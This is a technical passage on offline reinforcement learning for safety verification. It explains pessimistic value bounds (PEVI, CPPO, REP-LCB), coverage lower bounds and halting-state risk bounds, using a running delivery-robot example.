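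For the delivery robot's target policy, the average width at one step is 0.050:

| Surface | Share of the policy's time | Width | Contribution | Share of the average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 50% | 0.011 | 0.005 | 11% |
| Wet | 40% | 0.032 | 0.013 | 26% |
| Ice | 10% | 0.316 | 0.032 | 64% |

The policy spends a tenth of its time on ice, but ice accounts for 64% of the width. Another 990 transitions on ice would reduce the average width to 0.021, compared with 0.047 for another 990 in the usual proportions.

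Even so, the bound is far from useful over long runs. If each of 100 steps has 10,000 transitions in these proportions, the widths add up to about 5, so the penalties would exceed the largest possible value of 1 even if β were only 1. Reducing the total width to 0.01 would take about 2.5 billion transitions per step.

Pessimism about the model is different from aversion to bad luck. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) combines the two for systems with finitely many states. Its method also runs value iteration with a penalty, but the objective gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. The data it needs grow exponentially with x, the degree of risk aversion divided by 1−γ, and the paper proves that no method can avoid this in the worst case. The main term in its bound is about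 220 times larger at x = 10 than for an almost risk-neutral objective, and 1.2 million times larger at x = 20. A verifier with a limit on the probability of an accident doesn't need this extra data, because that probability is already an ordinary average.

### CPPO: taking the worst plausible model

When the features are learned, the verifier has no width that bounds the error at each state. Constrained Pessimistic Policy Optimization (CPPO), by Uehara and Sun, avoids the need for one by working with whole models:

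1. Find the maximum likelihood fit.
2. Keep every candidate model close to that fit.
3. Score each policy by its lowest value in any of the models kept.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

Uehara and Sun measure closeness in two ways. One averages the squared total variation distance from the fit over the recorded state-action pairs. The other, which is usually easier to calculate, keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is nearly as high as the maximum.

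The score is a lower bound for every policy, whether or not the data cover it. The proof takes three lines:

1. With probability at least 1−δ, the true law P is among the models kept.
2. If it is, the lowest value of π in those models is at most V(π, P), because P is one of them.
3. Whether P is among them does not depend on π, so the bound holds for all policies at once.

The first line needs realizability and a wide enough margin. For the likelihood version with N candidates, a margin of log(N/δ) is enough. The ratio of any candidate's likelihood to the true law's has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. By a union bound over the N candidates, the probability that any candidate's log-likelihood exceeds the true law's by more than the margin is at most δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the verifier should keep every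 model whose total log-likelihood is within 16.8 of the maximum.

The bound holds for all policies at once, so it remains valid for a policy chosen using the same data. It also covers policies whose actions depend on the whole history of a run.

### A valid bound may be too loose to use

A lower bound is valid if it is never above the true value, and tight if it is close to that value. CPPO's bound is valid whatever the coverage, but it is tight only if the data cover the policy.

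In the new corridor example, if the recordings contain no left turns, the model with the clear passage and the one with the stairwell fit them equally well. CPPO therefore keeps both models and assigns a score of zero to a policy that turns left. That score is a valid lower bound even if the passage is clear, but the verifier can conclude from it only that the probability of an accident is at most 1.

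For low-rank models, Uehara and Sun bound the gap between a policy's true value and its score by

c · √( C · ω · rank(Σ) · log(cN/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ n) )

where c stands for unspecified constants, C is the relative condition number, and ω is the largest action ratio between the target and behaviour policies. If C or ω is infinite, the gap can be as large as the range of possible values.

This bound on the gap also gives a guarantee for the policy that CPPO chooses. That policy's true value is at least its score, which is at least the score of any other policy π. So its true value is below π's by at most the gap for π, and π is the only policy whose coverage matters.

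CPPO's worst case can be much closer to the direct estimate than PEVI's, as a single step shows. Suppose the robot is on dry floor with probability 50%, wet floor with probability 40% and ice with probability 10%. In the recordings, the collision rates on these surfaces are 0.1%, 5% and 20%, so the direct estimate of the collision probability is about 4%. With 100 possible rates for each surface, there are a million candidates, and CPPO's worst case is about 12%. Almost all of the increase comes from ice, where a rate of nearly 90% is still consistent with two collisions in ten transitions. PEVI's penalties for the same step, clipped so that no surface's collision rate exceeds 100%, give about 26%.

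CPPO's bound can fail if none of the candidates is right. Suppose again that every candidate gives wet floor and ice the same chance of a skid, when the true chances are 2% and 50%. With about 25 skids in 1,000 slippery transitions and the same margin of 16.8, CPPO keeps models with a skid rate of up to about 6.5%. For a policy that spends half its time on these surfaces, the worst case among these models is a skid on 3.2% of steps, while the true figure is 5.8%. More data would widen the gap, because the models kept would cluster more closely around the wrong skid rate.

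### REP-LCB: penalties from learned features

CPPO has to search all the plausible models for the worst one. REP-LCB, by Uehara and colleagues, fits only one model:

1. Fit φ̂ and μ̂ by maximum likelihood.
2. Compute the elliptical width as if φ̂ were the true feature map.
3. Subtract a multiple of that width from the reward, with the penalty capped at 2.
4. Find the policy with the highest value in the fitted model under the reduced reward.

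The last line is ordinary planning in a linear model, because the fitted law is linear in its own features. As with PEVI, a verifier can evaluate a given policy instead of searching for the best one.

Because this penalty doesn't bound the error at individual states, Uehara and colleagues prove a weaker result. With high probability, for every policy, the pessimistic score exceeds the true value by at most

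c · √( ω · log(N/δ) / ((1−γ) n) )

when averaged over starting states. This ω is the largest value of 1/π_b(a|s) over all states and actions. The allowance covers the first step of a run, which the one-step-back argument can't reach. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, γ is 0.99 and there are a million candidates, 10,000 transitions give an allowance of 0.58 times the unspecified constant c. With c = 1, reducing it to 0.01 would take about 34 million transitions.

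Averaging over starting states can hide a dangerous starting state. Suppose a robot begins 90% of its runs at a main dock, where it never has an accident, and 10% at a side dock, where half its runs end in an accident. Its true value is 0.95, so a score of 0.95 for both docks would be correct on average. But a verifier who relied on that score for runs from the side dock would expect a 5% accident rate instead of 50%. CPPO avoids this problem because the verifier can repeat the search for the worst model with the side dock as the only starting point.

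Whether the lower bound is valid also depends on the recorded actions. If the behaviour policy never turns left, ω is infinite and there is no guarantee. Maximum likelihood may return the model with the clear passage, and the learned features may make a left turn look like a common right turn, so that its penalty is small. REP-LCB could then score the policy close to 1 even though every run ends in the stairwell, while CPPO would still score it zero.

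### What the guarantees cost

Uehara and colleagues prove that REP-LCB's policy falls short of any policy π by at most

c · √( d⁴ · ω² · C · log(N/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ n) )

CPPO's bound contains the factor C·ω·rank(Σ), where REP-LCB's contains d⁴·ω²·C. For the robot, C is 100 and d and the rank are both 3. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the target policy always takes the same one, ω is 2 in both formulas. CPPO's factor is then 600 and REP-LCB's is 32,400. If the constants are equal, REP-LCB therefore needs 54 times as much data for the same guarantee.

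The difference grows with the number of actions, because CPPO's ω compares the target policy with the behaviour policy and is 1 if they act alike, whereas REP-LCB's ω is at least the number of actions. The formulas also measure reward differently. Uehara and Sun let each step's reward reach 1, so the total can reach 1/(1−γ), while Uehara and colleagues limit the total to 1. As a fraction of the largest possible total, REP-LCB's bound therefore has an extra factor of 1/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, this increases the data it needs by a further factor of 10,000.

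| | PEVI | CPPO | REP-LCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Known | Learned | Learned |
| Where the lower bound holds | At every state | From any chosen start | On average over starting states, with an allowance |
| Conditions for validity | The law is linear in the features | The true law is a candidate | The true law is a candidate and the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action |
| Computation | Linear regression | Search for the worst plausible model | One maximum likelihood fit, then planning |

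PEVI is the easiest to compute. Uehara and Sun say that CPPO's optimisation is not computationally efficient. A verifier with a fixed policy doesn't have to search over policies, but finding the worst model is still hard when the candidates are neural networks. Stopping the search early is also unsafe, because if the optimiser misses the worst model, the value it returns is too high and may not be a lower bound.

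As an alternative, Uehara and Sun propose drawing a new model from a Bayesian posterior each time they improve the policy. The models agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same error. The guarantee then holds on average over the prior rather than for every possible system, and the method doesn't give the verifier a lower bound to use.

CPPO also has to be modified for linear models with known features, because μ can be any function and maximum likelihood doesn't apply. Uehara and Sun instead keep the models whose predictions for a set of value functions are close to those of ridge regression. The error bound then grows with the logarithm of the number of policies considered, a dependence that CPPO otherwise avoids.

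### Tests with learned low-rank features

In REP-LCB, a maximum likelihood fit counts as a single operation, but it can take a great deal of computation. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022) point out in *Making Linear MDPs Practical via Contrastive Representation Learning* that ensuring the next-state probabilities add up to 1 during training requires a sum or integral over all next states, which is impractical for most robots.

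The paper's method, CTRL, trains the model to pick the real next state from among K artificial ones. As K goes to infinity, the result approaches the maximum likelihood fit. The theorems hold only in that limit, and the paper describes the size of the error for finite K as an open problem.

The version for fixed datasets, CTRL-LCB, uses the same kind of penalty as REP-LCB. Zhang and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a standard collection of recordings from simulated robots. They trained the features for 200,000 steps, froze them, and trained a policy for a million steps, repeating the experiment with four random seeds. They also included a term in the policy training to keep the policy close to the behaviour policy.

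The experiments used three robots, a half-cheetah, a hopper and a two-legged walker, with three datasets for each. "Medium" data come from a partly trained controller, "medium-replay" data come from that controller's training, and "medium-expert" data combine the medium data with recordings from an expert. On D4RL's scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The table gives averages over the three robots for CTRL-LCB and two of its competitors, CQL and CPC. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the data. CPC learns features by a different contrastive method and has no reward penalty.

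| Dataset | CTRL-LCB | CQL | CPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 57.2 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| Medium-expert | 104.9 | 90.7 | 91.0 |
| Medium-replay | 33.8 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| All nine | 65.3 | 63.7 | 58.9 |

CTRL-LCB has the highest overall average, but its lead over CQL comes from one task, the half-cheetah with medium-expert data, where it scored 99.3 and CQL scored 62.4. Without that task, CQL leads by about 64 to 61. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the medium-replay data may be too poor to produce features that allow learning a good policy.

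The comparison doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. CTRL-LCB and CPC differ in both their features and their penalties, and keeping the policy close to the behaviour policy is itself a form of pessimism. Zhang and colleagues varied the size of the width term in online experiments, where it serves as an exploration bonus. On a walking task with sparse rewards, the average score rose from 118 without the bonus to 697 with the largest one. This suggests that the learned width can identify unfamiliar situations, but not that it is large enough to cover the model's errors there. The D4RL scores are real returns, so a verifier can't tell from them whether the pessimistic estimates were lower.

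Later work has produced several more ways to learn such features, which researchers often call spectral representations. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers contrastive and variational methods as well as score matching. *Primal-Dual Spectral Representation for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) uses learned features for the verifier's task of estimating a policy's value from another policy's data. It factorises the transition law differently to avoid the difficulty of fitting probabilities that don't automatically add up to 1. But according to *Factorized Spectral Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), spectral methods learn from online interaction, so the learner can go back to situations that its model predicts badly, which a verifier with a fixed dataset can't do.

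Another reason to be careful with D4RL scores is that pessimistic methods can score well even when trained on the wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained such methods on D4RL datasets with the rewards replaced by zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often did much better than the behaviour policy, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. Pessimism keeps a policy close to the data, and many benchmark datasets contain mostly sensible behaviour, so staying close is enough to score well.

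Li and colleagues illustrate this with PEVI in a grid where the robot must reach a key without touching lava. The recordings stop early whenever the robot touches the lava, so the longest ones end at the key. PEVI treats whatever follows the end of a short recording as the worst possible outcome, and it finds the key when trained with any of the three wrong rewards. A policy that only imitates the data fails. Li and colleagues recommend training with wrong rewards as a control, to show how much of a method's performance comes from the rewards and how much comes from staying near the data. The CTRL-LCB comparison predates that recommendation.

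## What cannot be inferred from uncovered data

When the recordings contain no left turns, CPPO gives a score of zero to a policy that turns left. No method can get a more useful answer from the same recordings, because two systems can produce identical data and still have very different accident rates under the new policy.

### Two models with the same likelihood

Suppose someone deletes the ten icy transitions from the delivery robot's data. In one model the robot stays upright on ice, and in another it crashes there every time. The two models agree about everything else, so they assign the same probability to every remaining record. A target policy that enters ice in 10% of its runs and is safe on all other surfaces has an accident probability of 0 in the first model and 0.1 in the second.

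An estimator turns the data into a number x. The data are equally likely under both models, so x can't depend on which one is true. The error is |x| if the first model is true and |x − 0.1| if the second is. These errors add up to at least 0.1, so at least one is 0.05 or more. Randomising the estimate doesn't help, because the same inequality holds for the average errors.

An estimate of 0.05 minimizes the worst-case error, but it is wrong in both systems. It also can't be used to decide whether the policy meets a requirement such as "an accident in at most 1% of runs", which the policy meets in one system and violates in the other. Steier concludes that without some bound on coverage, one should report an interval for the policy's value, which here is 0 to 0.1.

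The verifier may know the 10% figure precisely, because a transition from wet floor onto ice counts as data about wet floor. The data can therefore show how often the robot reaches ice without showing what happens to it on the ice.

### Missing feature directions

The same argument works for any direction in feature space that the data miss. In a linear model with known features, let x be a direction with x·φ(s,a) = 0 for every state-action pair in the data distribution. Choose a function g of the next state whose values add up to zero, and replace μ(s') with μ(s') + g(s')x. The probability of moving to s' then changes by

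g(s') · ( x·φ(s,a) )

which is zero at every recorded pair. If g is small enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1, both laws are valid and no amount of data can separate them.

Over one step, the policy's accident probability differs between the two laws by x·ν times the sum of g over the accident states, where ν is the policy's average feature vector. Any estimator is wrong by at least half this difference in one of the two systems. An infinite mean-feature measure also comes from a direction x with x·φ = 0 throughout the data but x·ν ≠ 0, so it reflects a real obstacle to estimation and not just a weakness of one proof.

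Suppose all the data come from the half-dry, half-wet patch, where the robot collides on 2.55% of its steps. The collision rates on dry and wet floor must average 2.55%, but the rate on dry floor alone could be anything from 0 to 5.1%. The verifier therefore cannot evaluate a policy that stays on dry floor, but it can evaluate one that divides its time equally between dry and wet floor, because that policy's average features equal the patch's.

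### Thin coverage

A few recordings in a direction reduce the error there, but only at a limited rate. Pessimism removes spurious correlation, but Jin, Yang and Wang prove that nothing removes what they call intrinsic uncertainty, the estimation error along the best policy's own path. For any algorithm there is a linear MDP and a dataset for which

E[ shortfall / Σₕ E_π*[ √( φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ ) ] ] ≥ c

where π* is the best policy, the shortfall is the difference in value between π* and the algorithm's policy, and c is a positive constant. PEVI's upper bound has the same sum of widths, multiplied by 2β instead of c. Duan and Wang's lower bound does the same job for evaluating a fixed policy.

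A choice between two routes shows where such a limit comes from. Suppose the robot's usual route succeeds in 50% of runs, and a new route, tried 100 times, succeeds in either 45% or 55%. The recorded success rate on the new route has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Even the best decision rule picks the worse route about 16% of the time in at least one of the two cases, which lowers the success rate by 0.8 percentage points on average. With 10,000 trials, the same calculation for success rates of 49.5% and 50.5% gives a loss of 0.08 points. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces the unavoidable loss by a factor of ten, and it reduces the width by the same factor.

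### Well-covered features that nobody knows

Coverage can be excellent by every measure based on the true features and still be useless to someone who doesn't know those features. This happens in Proposition 5 of Agarwal and colleagues, the example with a separate coin toss for each of M states. If the recorded actions are random, half of them have the good action's features, so the best policy's relative condition number and action ratio are both 2.

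The proof is short. In a state that the data don't include, any choice of action is wrong with probability 1/2. A given state is missing from n runs with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − n/M. The expected share of states with the wrong action is therefore at least

½ · (1 − n/M)

or 1/4 when n is M/2. This share is also the policy's shortfall, because a wrong action loses the whole reward. It can't exceed 1, so if its average is at least 1/4, it must be above 1/8 with probability at least 1/8. With a million states and 10,000 runs, the learner picks the wrong action in about half of all states.

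Checking a given policy is easier here than finding a good one. About 5,000 of the 10,000 random actions match the policy's. The share of good outcomes among them estimates the policy's value to within about 1.4 percentage points, provided nobody chose the policy using the same data. But the verifier still can't tell which unrecorded states are dangerous.

### When only the value is linear

The positive results for linear models assume that the transition law is linear in the features. A weaker assumption is that only the policy's value is linear in the features, so that the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy is φ(s,a)·θ. This weaker assumption is not enough, even though θ contains only d unknown numbers.

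Suppose the robot rolls down a ramp into a loading bay and works there until it has an accident. Let v be the discounted probability of an accident, counted from the bay. With γ = 0.99, the value on the ramp is 0.99v, because the ramp is one step earlier. A single feature, equal to 0.99 on the ramp and 1 in the bay, makes the value linear with θ = v. If all the data come from the ramp, the relative condition number is at most 1.02, which is nearly perfect. But each record contains only the move from the ramp to the bay, so every value of v fits the data equally well.

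Each transition gives an equation between the value now and the value one step later:

φ(s,a)·θ = r + γ φ(s',a')·θ

On the ramp, this becomes 0.99θ = 0.99θ, which is true for any θ. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier result of this kind, in which even unlimited data with good feature coverage does not determine the best policy of a two-state system.

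Zanette (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, proves that even carefully chosen data can be insufficient when action values are linear in d known features. A helper chooses which state-action pairs to record, knowing all the possible systems but not which one is real. The learner then gets the exact reward and transition probabilities at each chosen pair. Even so, in some problems every method needs about (1/(1−γ))^d pairs, where γ is the discount factor, which is 10²⁰ pairs for γ = 0.99 and d = 10.

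The important information in these problems is in a tiny region of feature space, and the location of that region differs between systems. Equations from outside that region can cancel, as they do on the ramp. A learner that can choose each new pair after seeing the previous results solves some of these problems easily.

### Errors that grow with every step

With a fixed number of steps H and exact data, a learner could compute a policy's value by working backwards from the last step, using dH well-chosen state-action pairs. When the data are noisy, the error from noise can grow exponentially with H, as Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) show in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assume that the action values of every policy are linear in d known features of length at most 1, and that feature coverage is the best possible at every step, with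 a smallest eigenvalue of 1/d for Σ. Even then, any method needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

The system has m = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. The data cover both actions in every ordinary state equally often but never include the special state. The special state's feature vector is the sum of m ordinary feature vectors, divided by √m, so the special state's value must be √m times the average of m ordinary values. In each ordinary state, one of the two actions leads to the next step's special state. A small error in the ordinary values at the last step therefore grows by a factor of √m with each step backwards.

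At the last step, the reward in ordinary states is +1 or −1, and its average is either 0 or m^(−H/2). A run that starts in the special state has a value of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With d = 8 and H = 20, the two averages differ by about one millionth, so telling them apart takes on the order of a trillion samples.

A verifier normally knows the reward, so this version overstates the difficulty. Wang, Foster and Kakade also give a version with known rewards, in which only the transition probabilities are uncertain and the data come from a single behaviour policy. In that version, they assume linear action values only for the target policy, and the number of samples must still grow at least as fast as (d/2 − 1)^(H/2).

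### Why linear transition laws escape

In a linear MDP, repeatedly multiplying by a single matrix M, which Duan and Wang estimate, gives the policy's expected features at every later step. No feature vector is longer than 1, so the expected features can't be either, which means M can't keep lengthening a vector.

The ramp and the special state both violate this. On the ramp, M would have to turn 0.99 into 1, so it would turn the bay's 1 into 1.01. If the transition law were linear in this feature, the next-state probabilities from the bay would add up to 1.01. In the system by Wang, Foster and Kakade, the probabilities from the special state would add up to √m. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the theorems for linear MDPs don't apply to these systems with these features.

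Both systems become linear MDPs if every state-action pair gets its own feature. But the data then contain nothing in the directions for the bay and the special states, so the coverage coefficients are infinite, as they should be. Coverage looked good with the original features only because the value was linear in them and the transitions were not. The coefficient that Amortila and colleagues compute from data, which requires only a linear value, is also infinite for the ramp, so a verifier could use it to detect the problem that the relative condition number misses.

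Linear values alone do not guarantee Bellman completeness, which means that for any candidate value function at the next step, the expected reward plus next value is also a candidate. Linear transitions guarantee this, and Agarwal and colleagues show that low-rank transitions do so with the true features. Completeness matters because the estimated value function always has some error. When completeness holds, the regression can represent the average of the inaccurate next values. Averaging errors no larger than ε gives an error no larger than ε, so each step adds some error of its own but doesn't multiply the errors from later steps.

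### Every reachable state covered

In the systems above, the data leave out some states. Foster and colleagues show that learning a good policy can require many samples even when the data cover every state that any policy can reach. In their construction, every policy's density ratio is at most 16, which guarantees this coverage, and every policy's action values are among just two candidate value functions. Any algorithm with fewer than a constant times S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states, can still fall short of the best policy by a constant fraction of the largest possible value. This can happen in problems with only three steps, and the argument extends to evaluating a given policy.

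The trouble comes from data that cover too much. They include states that no policy can reach in the real system, and these create misleading correlations with the reachable ones. Foster and colleagues then require the data to come from actual policies, which rules out unreachable states but not very improbable ones. With a density ratio of up to C, the number of samples needed is then at least of order

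min{ S^(1/3)/(log S)², 2^(C/32), 2^(1/(1−γ)) }

This doesn't contradict the guarantees for maximum likelihood, because those depend on the number of candidate transition laws. For a given accuracy and discount factor, with N candidate laws and density ratios of at most 16, a number of samples proportional to log N is enough. Every method needs at least about S^(1/3) samples here, so log N must grow at least that fast. Two value functions can be compatible with an enormous number of transition laws, so giving the verifier a short list of value functions may not narrow down the dynamics much.

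### Experiments with pre-trained features

Worst-case systems might be rare in practice, so *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2021) tests for the same growth of errors in six standard simulated tasks. It uses features from neural networks already trained on the same task, which should favour good estimates. It estimates a fixed target policy's value by fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly regresses the reward plus the estimated next value on the features.

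Each dataset began with a million transitions from the target policy. The researchers then added transitions from random policies or from weaker versions of the controller, and the estimates got worse. On a simulated two-legged walker, the error rose as they added random transitions, even though a mixture of one million target transitions and two million random ones has no density ratio above 3. Across the tasks, they found large errors under fairly mild changes in the data, and tuning the method's settings didn't prevent them.

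Their analysis traces the growth to a d × d matrix L, which the verifier can compute from the recorded features and the target policy's features at the recorded next states. The error after T rounds contains powers of γL up to the T-th. If γL stretches some direction by 4% per round, an error in that direction grows about fiftyfold in 100 rounds. Such growth is a warning that the transition law isn't linear in the features or that there is too little data, but its absence doesn't prove that the law is linear.

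The experiments tested regression on values, with features from networks trained to do a task. They didn't test transition models fitted by maximum likelihood, whose one-step errors add up along a run instead of multiplying.

Zanette (2023), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, later covered the cases between completeness and the exponential lower bounds. A candidate value function's Bellman error is the amount by which it fails to satisfy the equation linking each value to the next. If the part of this error that the candidates cannot represent is never more than a fraction β of the whole, the paper's method minimises a quantity that is at least 1 − β² times the squared Bellman error. The loss of accuracy is then a factor of 1/(1 − β²), which is about 5 for β = 0.9 and 50 for β = 0.99.

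Unlike in earlier analyses, more data can remove the error caused by incompleteness. The guarantee still requires a bounded density ratio and a candidate set that contains the true value function. Adding candidates isn't a safe way to reduce β, because the larger set must also represent the expected next values of its new members.

### Good values, but no safe decision

Completeness isn't always enough either. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, prove that efficient learning isn't guaranteed even when the candidates include the best policy's action values, completeness holds, and the data cover the best policy.

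Their example can be restated with a robot that leaves a dock by one of two doors. Each door leads to a random position in its hall, A or B, and the door to hall B gives a slightly higher average reward, by an amount Δ. From any position the robot moves to its hall's exit, where it has three actions. The behaviour policy used both doors equally often and always took the same action at the exits. That action is best at exit B, but at exit A the best action is one of the two the policy never took. The best policy goes through hall B, so the data cover it with a density ratio of at most 2.

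To find hall B, the learner must work out which positions belong to it. The four candidate value functions don't help, because they give every position in both halls the same value. Records of single steps do help, but only if the same position appears at the end of one record and the start of another. With a million positions, that takes on the order of a thousand records. The alternative is to measure the difference in reward between the doors, which takes about 1/Δ² records. For a shortfall of at most ε, the lower bound is of order

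(1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² }

Liu and colleagues also prove a version for recordings of whole runs, in which the number of runs can grow exponentially with their length.

CPPO can succeed with data that cover only one good policy because it starts from a set of candidate transition laws. Here there are about 2^1,000,000 ways to divide a million positions between two halls, so the natural logarithm of the number of candidate laws is about 700,000. A verifier with only a good set of value functions can know the best achievable value at every position and still not know which door is safe.

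### States that a policy visits only once

Coverage can also look complete when the verifier judges a policy by its long-run average reward, because the occupancy then gives no weight to the start of a run. Suppose a policy has the robot cross ice once on leaving the dock and then work on dry floor indefinitely, with a reward of 1 for each step of work. Its long-run share of time on ice is zero, so recordings of normal operation on dry floor appear to cover it fully. Its average reward is 1 in a model where the robot crosses the ice and 0 in a model where it gets stuck there. The recordings fit both models equally well, so every estimator is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

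In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) prove that unlimited data from the states a policy visits in the long run may not be enough to learn a near-optimal policy. For systems with finitely many states, a modest amount of extra data solves this problem. Let T be the expected time the policy takes to reach some central state from the worst starting point. Each state-action pair the policy uses needs a number of records proportional to how often the policy uses it in the long run, plus a fixed number of order T². If T is 50 steps, the fixed number is about 2,500 records per pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

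The fixed number doesn't grow with the accuracy the verifier requires, and Zurek and colleagues show that it is close to the minimum. A discounted occupancy that starts at the dock avoids the oversight because it gives the first step a weight of 1% when γ = 0.99. Data from dry floor alone would then have an infinite density ratio, so the verifier would know that recordings from the ice were missing.

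## Bounding the risk that a policy leaves the covered region

A verifier that doesn't know what happens to a robot on ice can still get an upper limit on the robot's accident risk by counting every arrival on ice as an accident.

### A halting state for uncovered pairs

The verifier picks a covered region and changes the model so that any state-action pair outside it sends the run to an artificial halting state, where it stays. The exit probability is the chance that a run reaches this halting state.

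Imagine making the same change to the real system and running the original and the changed version with the same random outcomes. The two runs are identical until the first uncovered pair. If a run never reaches one, it has an accident in both versions or in neither. If it does reach one, nobody knows what would happen next in the real system, so the verifier assumes an accident. Therefore

Pr(accident) ≤ Pr_halt(accident) + Pr_halt(exit)

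where both probabilities on the right refer to the real system with the halting state added. Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this inequality and point out that it holds for any choice of region.

A verifier can add a halting state to the learned model, though not to a real warehouse. If the real system is given the same halting state in the analysis, the two modified versions agree exactly at uncovered pairs, because both jump to that state. It follows from the telescoping sum used in the simulation lemma that their failure probabilities differ by at most the sum of the one-step errors at covered pairs.

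For the delivery robot, let the region include dry and wet floor but not ice. Suppose that in the halted model 0.5% of 100-step runs end in a collision and 2% end on ice, and that the one-step errors add up to at most 1%. The real collision probability is then at most

0.5% + 2% + 1% = 3.5%

The verifier needs to add the 1% allowance only once, because "collision or exit" is a single event. Bounding collisions and exits separately would add it twice and give 4.5%. The allowance also has to cover any slides from wet floor onto ice that are missing from the recordings, because these count as model error on wet floor.

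With a limit of 3.5%, the verifier can approve the policy against a requirement of 5% but not against one of 3%. It can't reject the policy at 3% either, because the real probability could be close to zero. To reject it, the verifier would need predicted collisions inside the covered region to exceed the requirement by more than the allowance.

### Lemma 6 of FLAMBE

Agarwal and colleagues define the covered region by feature directions. At step h it contains the pairs with

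φ(s,a)ᵀ Σₕ⁻¹ φ(s,a) ≤ 1

where φ is the true feature map. Σₕ is the sum of the second-moment matrices of all the policies that collected data, plus a small ridge term. Let f be any function between 0 and 1 that is zero at the halting state, such as an indicator that the run has had an accident. Let ε be the limit from Corollary 5 on the model's squared error, carried back one step. Lemma 6 then states that, for any policy,

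E_halt[f] − HA√ε ≤ Ê[f] ≤ E_halt[f] + HA√ε + Pr_halt(exit)

Here H is the number of steps, A is the number of actions, E_halt is an average in the real system with the halting state, and Ê is an average in the learned model without one.

The left-hand inequality matters most to a verifier because it means the learned model can't miss many of the accidents that happen before a run leaves the region. The exit probability appears on the right because the learned model keeps running after an exit and may predict accidents that the halted system never reaches. If the verifier also adds the halting state to the learned model, the exit term disappears from this comparison and only HA√ε remains.

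The proof uses the one-step-back bound that follows from Corollary 5. Halting keeps the factor √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) in that bound at or below 1. The model's average error over the next states of a covered pair, under random actions, is therefore small, but the model can still be badly wrong at a few of those states.

The threshold of 1 suits an algorithm that adds up data from many policies. In a single dataset, φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is 1.1 for dry floor, 10.1 for wet floor and 1,000 for ice, so a threshold of 1 would count even dry floor as uncovered. A threshold of 20 would include dry and wet floor, but the same proof would then multiply the error by √20. With two actions, 100 steps and a million candidate models, an allowance of 1% would require about 270 billion transitions at each step, so the allowance in the robot example would have to come from a sharper bound.

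### MOReL's pessimistic model

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a halting state to learn policies from a fixed dataset. A state-action pair is known if the total variation distance between the learned and true transition distributions can be guaranteed to be at most α. All other pairs are unknown, including those where the model is accurate but the bound can't be guaranteed.

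From an unknown pair, the run moves to the halting state, where it receives a large negative reward at every step. Let rewards lie between −R and R, let the reward at the halting state be −R, and let D be the total variation distance between the real and modelled distributions of starting states. Their Theorem 1 gives

V_halt(π, P̂) ≤ V(π, P) + 2R·D/(1−γ) + 2γR·α/(1−γ)²

Subtracting the two error terms from the pessimistic value therefore gives a lower bound on the real value. This bound needs no exit term, because no outcome in the real system is worse than receiving −R forever.

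In the other direction, the pessimistic value can fall short of the real one by the same two error terms plus

2R · E[γ^T] / (1−γ)

where T is the step at which the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real system. E[γ^T] is a discounted exit probability, so early exits count for more. If a policy often leaves the known region, the lower bound is still valid but may be too low to be useful.

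The proof matches a run in the learned model with a run in the real system. At each known pair, the two can take the same next step with probability at least 1−α. If α = 0.0001, they separate within 100 steps with probability at most about 1%, which would justify the allowance in the robot example.

Counting first exits gives a tighter bound than counting time spent outside the region. Suppose the robot slides onto ice, outside the region, at the first step in 2% of runs and never leaves it. Then E[γ^T] is 0.02. Kidambi and colleagues also give a bound based on occupancy, which divides the share of time on ice by 1−γ. For γ = 0.99 that bound is 2, which is useless because E[γ^T] can't exceed 1.

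### The 2020 experiments and later findings

Neural networks rarely come with a guarantee on total variation distance, so the practical version of MOReL uses an ensemble. It trains four networks on the same data from different random starting weights and compares the next states they predict for each state-action pair. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, it treats that state-action pair as unknown.

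Kidambi and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, with five datasets of a million steps for each. MOReL had the best average score on 12 of the 20 datasets, compared with 5 for the next best method. On the D4RL benchmark, its average was 64.4, against 54.9 for CQL. Its scores depended heavily on the quality of the data. On a simulated four-legged robot, MOReL scored 3,663 with recordings from a partly trained controller and 1,001 with recordings of random actions.

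They also plotted each policy's value in the pessimistic model against its real value during training. The pessimistic value never rose far above the real one, as a verifier would want. But they had chosen the method's settings by running policies in the real environment, and a verifier who could do that freely would have less need of a model.

Later work made it less clear why such methods score well. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true dynamics, leaving no model errors to penalise. Methods that penalise model uncertainty then failed completely on most environments. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a penalty measures model error. The halting inequality still holds, because it doesn't depend on how the policy was trained.

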